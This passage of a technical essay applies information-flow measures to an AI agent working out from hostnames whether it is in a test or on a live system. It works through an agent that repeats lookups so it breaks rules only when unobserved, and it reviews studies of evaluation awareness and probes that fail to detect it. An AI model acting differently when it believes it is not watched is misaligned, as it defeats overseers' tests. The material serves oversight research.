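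I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ over t of I(X₁…Xₜ ; Yₜ | Y₁…Yₜ₋₁)

Each term is what the observation at step t reveals about the situations up to that step, beyond what earlier observations had already revealed. The corresponding formula for mutual information has all n situations in every term, including those that come later. Mutual information therefore also counts the influence of observations on later situations:

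Mutual information = directed information + information fed back from observations to later situations

*Information Flow Decomposition in Feedback Systems* (2014) describes relations like this as a law of conservation. *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems* (2013) interprets directed information as the amount of information that one sequence causally conveys to another. Communication theory gives a further reason to use directed information, because the highest possible transmission rate in channels with memory and feedback is the maximum of the directed information, not of the mutual information.

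In the scheduler example, the mutual information between the request number and the situations is 1 bit. The directed information is zero because the whole bit is feedback. Directed information correctly shows that the tool leaked nothing. But an agent that sees the number and knows the scheduler's rule knows exactly where its next task will run. An operator who wants to measure what the agent can work out, rather than what a tool leaks, should therefore include the feedback.

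Like mutual information, directed information does not give the chance of a correct guess. Boreale and Pampaloni add that in the model of Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi, it is unclear whether the adversary can influence what it observes next.

### Knowledge that goes stale

An agent's situation can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as when an engineer promotes a staging copy to the live system. Suppose again that the agent remembers one hostname and looks up another in its next session, but that between sessions there is a 50% chance that the operator draws a new situation at random from the prior. The agent's chance of correctly naming its current situation is then 62.2%. The remembered hostname adds only about 2 percentage points, compared with 10 if the situation never changes.

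*Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets* (Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, 2014) models secrets that change over time. At each step, a rule that may depend on everything so far generates the current secret. The observer then either chooses an input and receives an output, or stops observing and commits to a final action. The observer's gain depends on that action and the history, so it can be defined to reflect the value of knowing the current secret, a past one or the whole sequence. The model can also limit how far back the observer remembers, much as a context window does.

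The best strategy again comes from working backwards. For each history h, the observer compares acting now with making another observation:

G(h) = max {best expected gain from acting now, best expected G after one more observation}

The researchers' main example is a police search for a drug dealer's stash, hidden in one of eight places. The police can watch one place at each step and eventually raid one. Every four steps, the dealer moves the stash to a random place, possibly the same one. If the police have to raid at a fixed time, their chance of success rises as they watch more places and drops when the stash moves.

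Suppose they have watched three places without success and the stash is about to move. A raid now would succeed one time in five. If they wait for the move and then watch one place, they find the stash with probability 1/8 and otherwise have to guess among seven places:

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4

So it is better to wait, even though the move makes everything they have learned useless. Mardziel and colleagues prove that an observer who can choose when to act never does worse with more time, as long as the gain does not depend on how much time the observer has. The chance of success at any fixed moment can stay low while the chance that an opportunity will come at some point keeps rising.

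The same applies to the rule-breaking agent from the earlier sections, which loses heavily if it breaks a rule in a test. A second hostname lookup raises its expected gain from 0.2125 to 0.304. The test harness never shows a production name, so the agent can repeat the lookup until it sees one and only then break the rule. With enough lookups, its expected gain approaches 0.5, the most it could gain with perfect knowledge. A calculation based on a few lookups would greatly understate what such an agent could gain during a long job.

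A penalty for each observation reduces the observer's gain from waiting, but may not reduce the harm to the other side. In one version of the police example, each observation subtracts c from the police's gain and a raid on the wrong place subtracts 1. The expected gain cannot exceed 1 − 7c, so observing is not worthwhile if c is 1/7 or more. If c is just below 1/7, the police gain almost nothing on average, but their best strategy is still to keep watching until they find the stash. Mardziel and colleagues acknowledge that their model measures only the observer's gain, which can be very different from the other side's loss.

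Changing a secret more often can make it easier to discover. In the paper's last example, a stash is on one floor of one of five buildings. Each of 24 gangs owns the same floor in every building and moves its stash between the buildings in its own fixed order. About half the time, the police can see which building the stash is in, but they can never see which floor. If the stash stayed in one building, they would have at most a 1 in 24 chance of finding the right floor. Each move gives them a clue to which gang owns the stash, and therefore which floor it is on. Similarly, an operator who rotates an agent's machines in a different order for each customer gives the agent a clue to which customer it is working for.

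## What one run teaches, and agents that believe something false

The leakage figures so far are mostly averages over everything an agent might observe. Someone investigating an incident has the log of one run and wants to know what the agent learned during that run. Chu, Hashimoto and Seki point out in *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) that a program with small average leakage can seem secure even though some of its runs leak the whole secret.

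Dynamic leakage is the leakage from one particular observation. In *Dynamic Leakage*, Bielova (2016) examined the existing measures and argued that the field needed a new one.

### When leakage comes out negative

The obvious definition takes the best expected gain after the observation that actually occurred and subtracts the best expected gain before it:

Dynamic leakage of y = V_g(X | y) − V_g(X)

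In the hostname example, the agent's best guess before the tool call is the test harness, T, which is right with probability 0.5. After it sees a production name, its best guess is P, the live system with administrator rights, which is right with probability 0.47. The dynamic leakage is therefore −0.03. By this measure the agent has lost information, although it has ruled out T and the probability of P has nearly quadrupled.

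Entropy has the same problem. In one of Bielova's examples, a two-bit secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. A program reveals only whether the secret is 00. If the secret is not 00, the observer learns that the first bit is 1, but the entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit.

### Scoring the old guess with the new evidence

In *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, Soares, Alvim and Fernandes trace the problem to the term V_g(X), which uses the prior to determine both what the observer would have done without the observation and how well that action would have worked. After the observation, the prior is still right about what the observer would have done, but it is out of date about how well the action would have worked. An agent without the hostname would have guessed T, but a production name shows that this guess would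 have been wrong in this run.

They explain their alternative with two colluding adversaries who want the same thing. Bob has seen nothing and tells Alice which action he would take. Alice has seen the output. She works out how well Bob's action and her own best action would do, using her own, better-informed probabilities for both. The leakage is the difference:

Dynamic leakage of y = max over w of Σ p(x | y) × g(w, x) − Σ p(x | y) × g(w₀, x)

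Here w₀ is the best action under the prior. If several actions tie, the formula averages over them.

For a production name, Alice guesses P and is right with probability 0.47. Bob guesses T, which is right with probability 0, so the leakage is 0.47. Only production names change the agent's guess, so the leakage is zero for the other two kinds of name.

| Hostname seen | How often | Obvious definition | Soares and colleagues' definition |
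|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generic | 0.2875 | −0.152 | 0 |
| Production | 0.2125 | −0.029 | 0.471 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both definitions average to 0.1, the additive leakage from earlier sections. But under the obvious definition the improvement comes from sandbox names, while under the new one it comes from production names. The averages agree because the posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior. Soares and colleagues prove that the averages agree for every gain function.

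They also prove that the new measure is never negative when it compares an observer before and after one observation, and that it is zero for a system that reveals nothing. With the gain function that reproduces Shannon entropy, it equals the relative entropy of the posterior to the prior:

D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ p(x | y) log [p(x | y) / p(x)]

In Bielova's example this is 3 bits instead of −0.33. For the production name it is 1.24 bits.

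### What the new definition costs

The analyst has to know who is better informed. If two sub-agents have seen different things, each can score the other's choices with its own probabilities, and neither will find that the other has chosen better. The formula gives a leakage of at least zero in both directions, so the analyst cannot tell from the number alone which of them knows more. Soares and colleagues therefore require that the less informed observer's evidence be a processed version of the better informed observer's. This condition holds for an agent before and after a tool call, because having no evidence is the extreme case of processing.

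The leakage can be negative again if the analyst knows something the agent does not. An incident reviewer, for example, usually knows which system the agent was on. Suppose the agent was on the staging copy, saw a production hostname and had to decide whether to delete records or ask first. Without the hostname it would have deleted them for a gain of 1, but after seeing it the agent asked, for a gain of 0.6. If the reviewer scores the run against the truth, the leakage is −0.4. It is 0.36 when scored with the agent's own posterior, because the system is live in 76% of the runs with a production hostname. Both figures are correct, because asking was the right choice given what the agent had seen, even though the copied hostname lowered its gain in this run.

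Leakage still depends on the gain function. A production name still has zero leakage for an agent that only has to say whether it is in P. So a reviewer who does not know the agent's goal needs a measure that covers every goal.

### Pointwise maximal leakage

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define such a measure as the largest factor by which one observation can multiply the expected gain, over all non-negative gain functions. It has a simple formula:

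Pointwise maximal leakage of y = log max over x of [p(x | y) / p(x)]

By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals the channel entry for x and y divided by p(y), the form given in *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025). The largest ratio is therefore the single-observation limit from the section on capacity. For a production name, this limit was about 3.8, or 1.91 bits. Some gain function always reaches the limit. One example here is a command worth 1 in P and nothing elsewhere.

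Pointwise maximal leakage still uses the prior in both roles, but it can't be negative. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if one situation becomes less likely, another must become more likely, and an observer with a stake in that situation gains.

The measure distinguishes between tools that have the same capacity. Saeidian and colleagues compare two channels for a secret with three equally likely values, both with a capacity of 1 bit. Every output of the first leaks exactly 1 bit. The second has an output that occurs in a sixth of runs and reveals the secret completely, leaking 1.58 bits. The contrast is greater between Smith's all-or-nothing program and the program that outputs the last nine bits of a 64-bit secret. Smith's program leaks 0.19 bits in seven runs out of eight and all 64 bits in the eighth, while the other leaks 9 bits every time.

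A reviewer can calculate the leakage of a log one entry at a time, starting each calculation from what the agent believed just before that entry. The sum is an upper limit on the leakage of the whole log. For two production names in a row, the entries leak 1.91 and 0.49 bits, and the total of 2.40 bits is exact because both names favour P. For a sandbox name followed by a production name, the sum is 3 bits but the true leakage is 2 bits, because the first name favours T and the second rules T out.

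An operator might set a limit that runs may exceed only rarely. The hostname lookup, for example, leaks at most 0.8 bits in 79% of runs. But Saeidian and colleagues show that processing the output can break such a guarantee. In their example, a tool leaks more than 0.26 bits in only one run out of six. A filter then merges each of the rare, revealing outputs with a common one, and every run then leaks 0.42 bits. The worst case improves, but every run now exceeds the 0.26-bit limit.

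A monitor also can't simply block the observations that leak most. If it replaced every production name with an error message, an agent that knew the rule would learn exactly as much from the error. Saeidian and colleagues report that earlier researchers gave up on dynamic leakage partly for this reason. Saeidian and colleagues accept that blocking can itself leak information, but argue that operators still need to know how much individual outputs reveal.

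*Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (Pan, 2023) removes the dependence on the prior by dividing the largest entry in the observation's column by the smallest. A generic name can therefore multiply the expected gain by at most 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, whatever the agent believed beforehand. For the other two names the limit is infinite, because each is impossible in at least one situation. The running figure for a log can also fall. In one of Pan's examples, it drops from 1.5 after the first answer to 1.15 after the second, because the second answer partly contradicts the first.

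### Certain and wrong

Apart from Pan's limit, these single-run measures assume the agent's prior is correct. *Belief in Information Flow* begins with an attacker whose prior is wrong. A usually reliable informant has said that a password is A, so the attacker gives A a probability of 98%, and B and C 1% each. The password is actually C. The attacker tries A, the system rejects it, and the attacker now gives B and C a probability of 50% each.

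The attacker used to be almost sure of something false and now gives the truth an even chance. Its entropy has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so a measure based on uncertainty would show no leak. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider conclude that certainty and accuracy are separate properties of a belief, and that a leak is a gain in accuracy.

They measure inaccuracy by the relative entropy of the truth to the belief. The truth has probability 1, so the sum reduces to a single term, −log b(x*), where b is the belief and x* is the true value. The flow of information is the reduction in inaccuracy:

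Accuracy gained = log [b′(x*) / b(x*)]

Here b′ is the belief after the observation. The attacker gains log (0.5/0.01) = 5.64 bits. If the password had been A, the attacker would have gained only 0.03 bits from the successful login, because it would have confirmed what they already believed. A second failed attempt, with B, adds one more bit. The gains from successive attempts always add up to the total gain, which here is 6.64 bits. Two bits are enough to store the password, and the rest of the information corrected the attacker's mistaken belief.

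An observer who reasons perfectly can still end up with a less accurate belief. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that reports a secret bit correctly 99% of the time. An observer who initially considers both values equally likely and then receives a false report becomes more certain but loses 5.64 bits of accuracy.

The same formula applies to the hostname. If the agent's prior is correct, the accuracy it gains depends on where it really is:

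| True situation | Sandbox name | Generic name | Production name |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, test harness | 0.68 | −0.52 | impossible |
| S, staging copy | −0.32 | 0.48 | −0.09 |
| L, live, low privilege | impossible | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| P, live, administrator | impossible | −0.52 | 1.91 |
| Average, weighted by the posterior | 0.48 | 0.11 | 1.24 |
| Largest | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.91 |

The averages are the relative entropies of posterior to prior from Soares and colleagues' measure, and the largest values are the pointwise maximal leakages. So the three measures differ only in what the analyst assumes about the true situation. If the analyst knows that situation, they can read off its entry; otherwise, they can use the average or the worst case.

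### Beliefs and the chance of a correct guess

Accuracy in bits has the same weakness as mutual information, since it does not give the chance of a correct guess. Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi (2010), in *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, combine beliefs with Smith's approach. The observer chooses the guess that its beliefs favour, but the true probabilities determine how often that guess is right:

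Belief-vulnerability = Σ over y of p(x_y, y)

Here x_y is the situation the observer thinks most likely after seeing y, and p is the true joint probability. If the observer's beliefs are correct, this is the ordinary posterior vulnerability.

In their main example, the secret is a number from 0 to 3, all equally likely, and the observer completely trusts a tip about whether it is odd or even. The observer's chance of guessing the secret is 25% with no tip, 50% if the tip is always right, and zero if it is always wrong, so a false belief can leave the observer worse off than having no tip.

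An observation can correct a false belief only if it can contradict that belief. Suppose the tip is right only 2% of the time, so the chance of a correct guess is 1%. One program reveals whether the number is at least 2. Either answer leaves one odd and one even number, so the observer never notices the mistake, and the chance rises only to 2%. Another program outputs 0 for the number 0, 1 for 1 or 2, and 2 for 3. Outputs 0 and 2 identify the number whatever the tip was, so the chance rises to 51%.

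The first program leaks 1 bit to this observer, the same as to one with no tip, but this observer is still almost always wrong. The second program leaks 5.67 bits, mainly because the observer's starting chance of being right was so low. Hamadou and colleagues therefore pay more attention to the remaining uncertainty than to the leakage.

### An agent with the wrong prior

Suppose the agent in the running example believes that only 2% of runs are tests, when the true figure is 50%. It keeps the other three situations in their correct proportions, giving S 49% and L and P 24.5% each. When it sees a sandbox name, it raises the probability of T from 2% to 7.5% and guesses that it is on the staging copy. The true probability of T given that name is 80%. If the run is a test, the agent's guess is wrong even though it has gained 1.92 bits of accuracy, nearly three times as much as an agent with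 the correct prior would gain.

Each further sandbox name doubles the odds of T against S, provided each comes from a fresh machine. This agent would need five in a row before it thought a test more likely than staging. If it had started by giving tests a probability of zero, no number of sandbox names would change that, and a single one would make it certain that it was on the staging copy. Its entropy would fall from 1.5 bits to zero, as if it had learned everything, but it would be wrong 80% of the time. Clarkson and colleagues avoid the infinite inaccuracy that a zero probability causes here by requiring beliefs to give every possibility some minimum probability.

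The opposite mistake is less harmful here. An agent that believes 98% of runs are tests guesses T unless it sees a production name, as it would with the correct prior. A production name rules out T, however confident the agent was in it. If the agent is in P, it gains 6.56 bits of accuracy from seeing the name.

An agent can also be wrong about the channel. Suppose its prior is correct, but the developers have changed the test harness to always show production names, and the agent does not know this. It then mistakes every test for a live system.

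| Agent's beliefs | Naming the situation: before | After | Delete or ask: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8275 |
| 2% of runs are tests | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 98% of runs are tests | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8275 |
| Unaware of the new harness | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.6275 |

The hostname multiplies the chance of naming the situation correctly by 1.2 for both the correct agent and the agent that expects few tests, so both have a min-entropy leakage of 0.26 bits. But the agent that expects few tests is only half as likely as the correct agent to name its situation correctly. In the deletion task, it gains more from the hostname than the correct agent does, 0.2 against 0.0775, because it starts out too cautious. The agent that does not know about the new harness would do better without the hostname in both tasks.

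The developers' trick works only if the agent doesn't know about it. An agent that knew about the new harness could correctly identify its situation 70% of the time, more often than with the old harness. It would guess T after seeing a production name, and it would know that it was on the staging copy after seeing a sandbox name.

### Which measure for which question

The average over runs is the right measure for choosing between two designs of a tool, because a single run can be misleading. Soares and colleagues imagine a company that answers yes-or-no questions about health data and gives the true answer with probability 2/3. To protect privacy further, the company adds a filter that changes half of the yeses to no. On average, the filter can only help privacy. But suppose the true answer is no and the unfiltered output is yes. An attacker who sees that output guesses yes and is wrong.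 If the filter changes it to no, an attacker who sees the filtered answer guesses no and is right, so someone who judged the filter by this run would remove it.

A reviewer reading the log of one run needs to measure what the agent learned in that run, not the average over possible runs. If the reviewer knows which decision the agent faced, Soares and colleagues' measure gives the value of each observation for that decision. Otherwise, pointwise maximal leakage gives an upper bound on an observation's value for any goal with non-negative gains. Both require a prior and a channel, so the reviewer has to know how often other situations would have produced the same log entry.

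If the agent may be misled, the reviewer should compare its beliefs with the truth, using accuracy for the beliefs and belief-vulnerability for the guesses that follow from them. The calculations above assume that the agent's mistakes are known and that it updates by Bayes' rule, which a language model may not do. With a real agent, the reviewer has to find out what it believed before and after each observation, and the log usually doesn't provide enough evidence for that.

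## Information in the context and knowledge in the agent

Leakage measures what an ideal reader could learn from an agent's context. The agent may overlook or misread a clue, so a large leak doesn't establish that the agent knows anything. The agent may also understand a clue without changing its behavior. It is hard to say what would establish that an agent knows something.

### Information without knowledge

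In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) considers physical systems in general and asks what measurement would test a claim that knowledge is building up in a particular region inside a sealed container. Mutual information between the region and its surroundings is an obvious candidate, because it requires no assumptions about how the region stores knowledge.

Flint's counterexample is a computer that uses a camera to find an object in a shipping container and then records the object's position in memory. If we repeat the search many times with the object in different places, the memory will have high mutual information with the position. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case, where photons excite electrons and break chemical bonds. Over time these traces also gain high mutual information with the object's position, yet nobody would say the case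 knows where the object is.

One commenter replied that the result depends on the prior. The traces also reflect everything else that affected the light, so an observer who is uncertain about those influences can learn little from them. Another pointed out that measuring less precisely removes the information in the case but not the information in the memory. Both replies make the case a weaker example, but the difficulty remains because some passive objects, such as photographic film, do record light clearly.

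Flint's other example is a rock, which is a perfect map of itself because any variable has perfect mutual information with itself. But the rock cannot use the map. Similarly, an agent's context window holds clues whether or not the model uses them. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because it must also be useful and accessible.

### Knowledge as effective action

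One could next look for knowledge in what a system does. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later post in Flint's sequence, considers a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it only once. At first the computer has about the same chance of success wherever the satellite is. Acquiring knowledge makes its performance more sensitive to the state of the world, because as it homes in on one position, it becomes likely to succeed if the satellite is there and likely to fail if the satellite is elsewhere.

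Flint turns this into a test. A system adapts to one environment and is suddenly moved to a different one, where its performance is compared with that of a system that was there from the start. A go-kart that sees a right turn coming and prepares for it will do badly if the turn suddenly becomes a left turn. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall will do equally well either way. Recording all its sensor data on a hard drive would give the simpler go-kart very high mutual information with the track but would not change this result, so the test correctly distinguishes recording from knowing.

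We can apply the test to the agent that has to delete old records or ask first. Suppose it sees a sandbox name in the test harness and decides to delete without asking, but an experimenter moves it to the live system with administrator rights before it acts. Its gain is 0. If it had started on the live system, it would have seen a production name 80% of the time and asked, for an expected gain of 0.48. An agent that always deletes without looking at the hostname gets 0 in both cases, so it has no knowledge by this test.

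Flint rejects the action-based definition of knowledge with the counterexample of a ship that maps a coastline accurately and then sinks before anyone acts on the map. Under that definition, the ship never held any knowledge of the coastline, although anyone aboard could have watched the map being drawn.

One commenter replied that the examples use "containing knowledge" in two senses. The sunken map contains knowledge regardless of who can reach it, while the go-kart's hard drive contains none that the go-kart can use. If we count the map, we should also count the hard drive, since someone could retrieve that too. The commenter added that the two differ in degree, because a driver could use a map almost immediately but would need a lot of computation to work out the shape of a track from raw sensor data.

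Another commenter proposed defining knowledge relative to an agent. A map contains knowledge of the coast for a helmsman to the extent that he can adapt his steering to the coast using only the map. Ten thousand hours of video filmed from ships would contain less knowledge for him, even if the whole coastline could be worked out from it, because he could not use it to steer until he had watched it.

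### Whose goal?

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to defining useful information by a goal that somebody assigns from outside. They argue that such information has meaning for the scientist who chose the goal rather than for the system. They instead use a goal that belongs to the system itself, its continued existence, and measure it by viability, defined as minus the Shannon entropy of the system's state. A living animal has high viability because it stays within a small range of states, while dust has low viability because it can be in very many.

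Researchers can find out which information matters by scrambling the correlations between systems and their surroundings and measuring how much viability falls. Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean changes it little over the next hour. But if birds hide food for the winter and are then moved to random places, they can't find it, and more of them die. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that can remain after scrambling without reducing viability.

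Survival is a poor goal to measure most AI agents by. An agent that mistakes a live database for a copy keeps running just as well as one that does not, so by this measure the difference would usually have no meaning for the agent. The scrambling method is more useful, and it works equally well with a gain function in place of viability.

Suppose an experimenter shuffles hostnames between runs, and the agent still asks before deleting when it sees a production name and deletes without asking otherwise. Its expected gain falls from 0.8275 to 0.718. This loss of 0.109 is larger than the hostname's additive leakage of 0.0775 because the agent still trusts the shuffled names. An ideal agent that knew about the shuffling would ignore them and have an expected gain of 0.75. If the experimenter instead hides only the difference between sandbox and generic names, the mutual information falls from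 0.54 to 0.35 bits, but the agent's expected gain doesn't change. About a third of the information in the hostname is therefore irrelevant to what the agent does.

Shuffling measures how well this particular agent uses the hostname, so the measured value can be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. Similarly, an agent that deleted records only after seeing a production name would do better with shuffled names.

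### What g-leakage leaves out

g-leakage answers part of Flint's challenge. It assigns no value to a fact that could not improve any decision the agent faces. It also handles the sunken map correctly, because it measures what a reader could gain from the map, whether or not anybody reads it.

However, g-leakage does not capture how accessible the information is. If the traces in the computer's case determine the object's position, they have the same g-leakage as the computer's memory, because an ideal reader can decode them without effort. The same is true of the go-kart's hard drive and of a hundred thousand lines of raw logs in an agent's context.

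Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the missing part by restricting the reader. They choose a set V of prediction rules, each of which turns an observation into a probability for every situation. V might contain all linear rules, for example, or everything a certain kind of neural network can compute. The remaining uncertainty is the average logarithmic loss of the best rule in the set:

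H_V(X | Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(x | y)

Here f(x | y) is the probability that the rule gives the true situation x after observation y. H_V(X) is the same quantity for a reader with no observation. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Y)

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals the mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that a reader can always ignore the observation, so V-information is never negative.

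The main example for V-information is an encrypted message. Someone who knows the public key and has unlimited computing power can recover the text, so the encrypted message and the plain text have the same mutual information with anything the text is about. For a reader that understands language but can't break codes, the encrypted message has almost no V-information and the plain text has plenty. Decryption therefore creates usable information, so V-information violates the data-processing inequality and can be higher for a short summary than for the raw logs it came from.

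For an agent, it is hard to decide what belongs in V. A model that cannot decode a scrambled hostname on its own may be able to write a short program that does. V therefore has to describe the model together with its tools and the time it may spend, and an operator who gives the agent a code interpreter increases the usable information in what it reads.

V-information uses a logarithmic score, but we can restrict the reader in the same way for any gain function, by taking the best strategy within its abilities. Consider four agents that differ in which hostnames they can recognise:

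| What the agent recognises | Usable information | Benefit for deleting or asking |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of name | 0.54 bits | 0.0775 |
| Only production names | 0.35 bits | 0.0775 |
| Only sandbox names | 0.40 bits | 0.05 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The agent that recognises only sandbox names can use more information than the one that recognises only production names, but benefits less from it. A measure of what an agent can do with a clue therefore needs to account separately for how much information the agent can use and how much that information helps it.

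V-information still describes the best reader in a set, averaged over cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which compares the probability a model assigns to the true answer with and without the input. This measure is negative when the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. It is close to Clarkson and colleagues' measure of accuracy, discussed in the previous section.

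### Asking the agent

An evaluator cannot tell from any of these definitions what a given agent knows. That requires evidence about whether information is present, recoverable and used. Information is present if an ideal reader could infer the situation from the context. It is recoverable if the evaluator can get it out of the agent by some method, such as asking a question. The agent uses it if changing the information would change what the agent does.

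The simplest way to recover information from an agent is to ask it, but the agent may not answer truthfully. This is partly why Flint wanted a definition that does not depend on a system's normal outputs. Asking also changes the context. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether something looks like a test suggests to the model that it might be one. The model may then work out an answer that it would never otherwise have considered.

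Evaluators can instead search the model's written reasoning for spontaneous remarks about being tested. The two methods can give opposite results. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by AISI of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
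| Mentioned it spontaneously | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Awareness of evaluation more than tripled on the first measure but fell by about four fifths on the second. Opus 4.6 may have often recognised the tests without saying so, or it may have rarely considered whether it was being tested until asked, and then been better at working out the answer. We can't tell which from its answers to later questions, because they show what the model can infer when prompted, not what it had inferred at the time.

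### Reading activations

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some fact from them, so an evaluator can look for the fact without asking the agent.

Nguyen and colleagues built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave the model contrasting pairs of texts, such as one exchange in which the assistant says it is being evaluated and another in which it says it is not. The average difference between the model's activations on the two sides gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations point that way. They built one probe for each of the model's 80 layers from each of six sets of training texts, 480 in all. The best probes separated tests from real use much better than random directions or prompt length did, but the researchers chose the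 best layers using the same test data they used to report those scores.

A successful probe shows that a linear formula can read the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by telling the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then added the probe's direction to the activations to change the model's representation of whether it was being tested. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

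The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it seemed to be in a test, but steering with the direction the probe had found gave little control over that dependence. The researchers also tried steering with individual features from a separate tool for interpreting activations, and recovered at most 25%. One feature that recovered over 20% represented Japanese emoticons. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence that the steered feature's label is accurate.

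Probes can also miss information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a network may encode a fact in a highly nonlinear form, which has high mutual information with the fact but gives a simple decoder little usable information about it. A linear probe estimates V-information with V limited to linear rules, so it may miss information that the rest of the network can use.

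### A model that marks its own suspicions

To check a probe properly, an evaluator needs to know whether the model recognised a prompt as a test. The prompt's origin is not enough to determine this, because a model may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and real users sometimes send things that look like tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create reliable labels by training a model to reveal when it recognises a test. Researchers call a model with a deliberately instilled trait a model organism.

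The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of AI models called X100. According to the documents, an X100 model adds a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. Qwen learned the habit, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test and whether to add the sign, so the researchers trained it further on transcripts edited to keep the sign and remove this reasoning.

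The sign appeared at very different rates on different kinds of prompt. In each condition below, the instructions also told the model that it was an X100:

| Prompts | Told nothing more | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
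| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The model's use of the sign depends strongly on what it has been told, which is good evidence that the sign is about evaluation and not just question formats. When the model was told nothing, it tended to use the sign on prompts that the original model had described in its reasoning as test questions (rank correlation 0.42). Its use of the sign had almost no correlation with the original model's suspicions that a user was testing its intentions (−0.09).

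Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations, using three kinds of method built on the original model. They tested ten linear probes. They also used the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation is likely to promote later in the output, and tried 22 ways of scoring those words. The third method was an Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations in plain language. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each method. The AUC is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen response with the sign above a randomly chosen response without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

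| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain prompts with planted hints of a test. On Triggers, no method clearly beat guessing. Even these figures overstate performance, because they come from the best of many versions. Another probe scored 0.931 on BBH but 0.477 on WildChat. The high scores on BBH are also hard to interpret, because the prompt's first word alone predicts the sign there with an AUC of 0.973.

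The results suggest that current methods can't reliably detect unspoken awareness of evaluation, even in a setting the researchers describe as easy in some ways, though the sign may be an imperfect label for that awareness. The model could have learned to add the sign to anything resembling a benchmark question, without representing that it is in a test the way an untrained model would. In that case, the probes failed to detect a learned habit, which they weren't built to find.

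The model organism can't yet provide labels for agents, the setting where an operator most needs them. On two sets of tasks that involve tools, the sign appeared in at most 6.3% of runs, even when the instructions identified the run as an evaluation, because these tasks differ too much from the training examples.

### Inferring beliefs from choices

Actions are the most direct evidence of what an agent uses. In the deletion task, asking first is worth 0.6, so a single choice shows only whether the agent's probability that the system is not live is above or below 0.6. An experimenter can learn more by varying the value of asking. An ideal agent switches from deleting to asking when that value reaches its probability that the system is not live, which is 0.70 after a generic hostname.

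This works only if the experimenter knows how the agent values each outcome. If an agent secretly valued deleting live records half as much as deleting copies, rather than at zero, it would switch at 0.62 after a production name. The experimenter would then conclude that it gave a 62% probability to the system not being live. The correct figure is 24%, which the agent may know. An agent that always takes the same action may also know more than its behavior shows, because some facts do not change the best action.

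Behaviour can reveal a lot, though, when there are enough choices to observe. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can reconstruct a model of a sufficiently capable agent's environment from how the agent pursues different goals. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and that each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. An agent is sufficiently capable if, for every goal with up to n successive steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

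The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an action has some unknown probability p of leading to a particular state. The experimenter asks the agent to repeat the action many times and either reach the state at most k times or reach it more than k times. The agent has to commit to one of these with its first move. A capable agent picks the likelier one, so as k increases, its choice switches when k passes the expected number of successes. The switching point reveals p, with an error of at most

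√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

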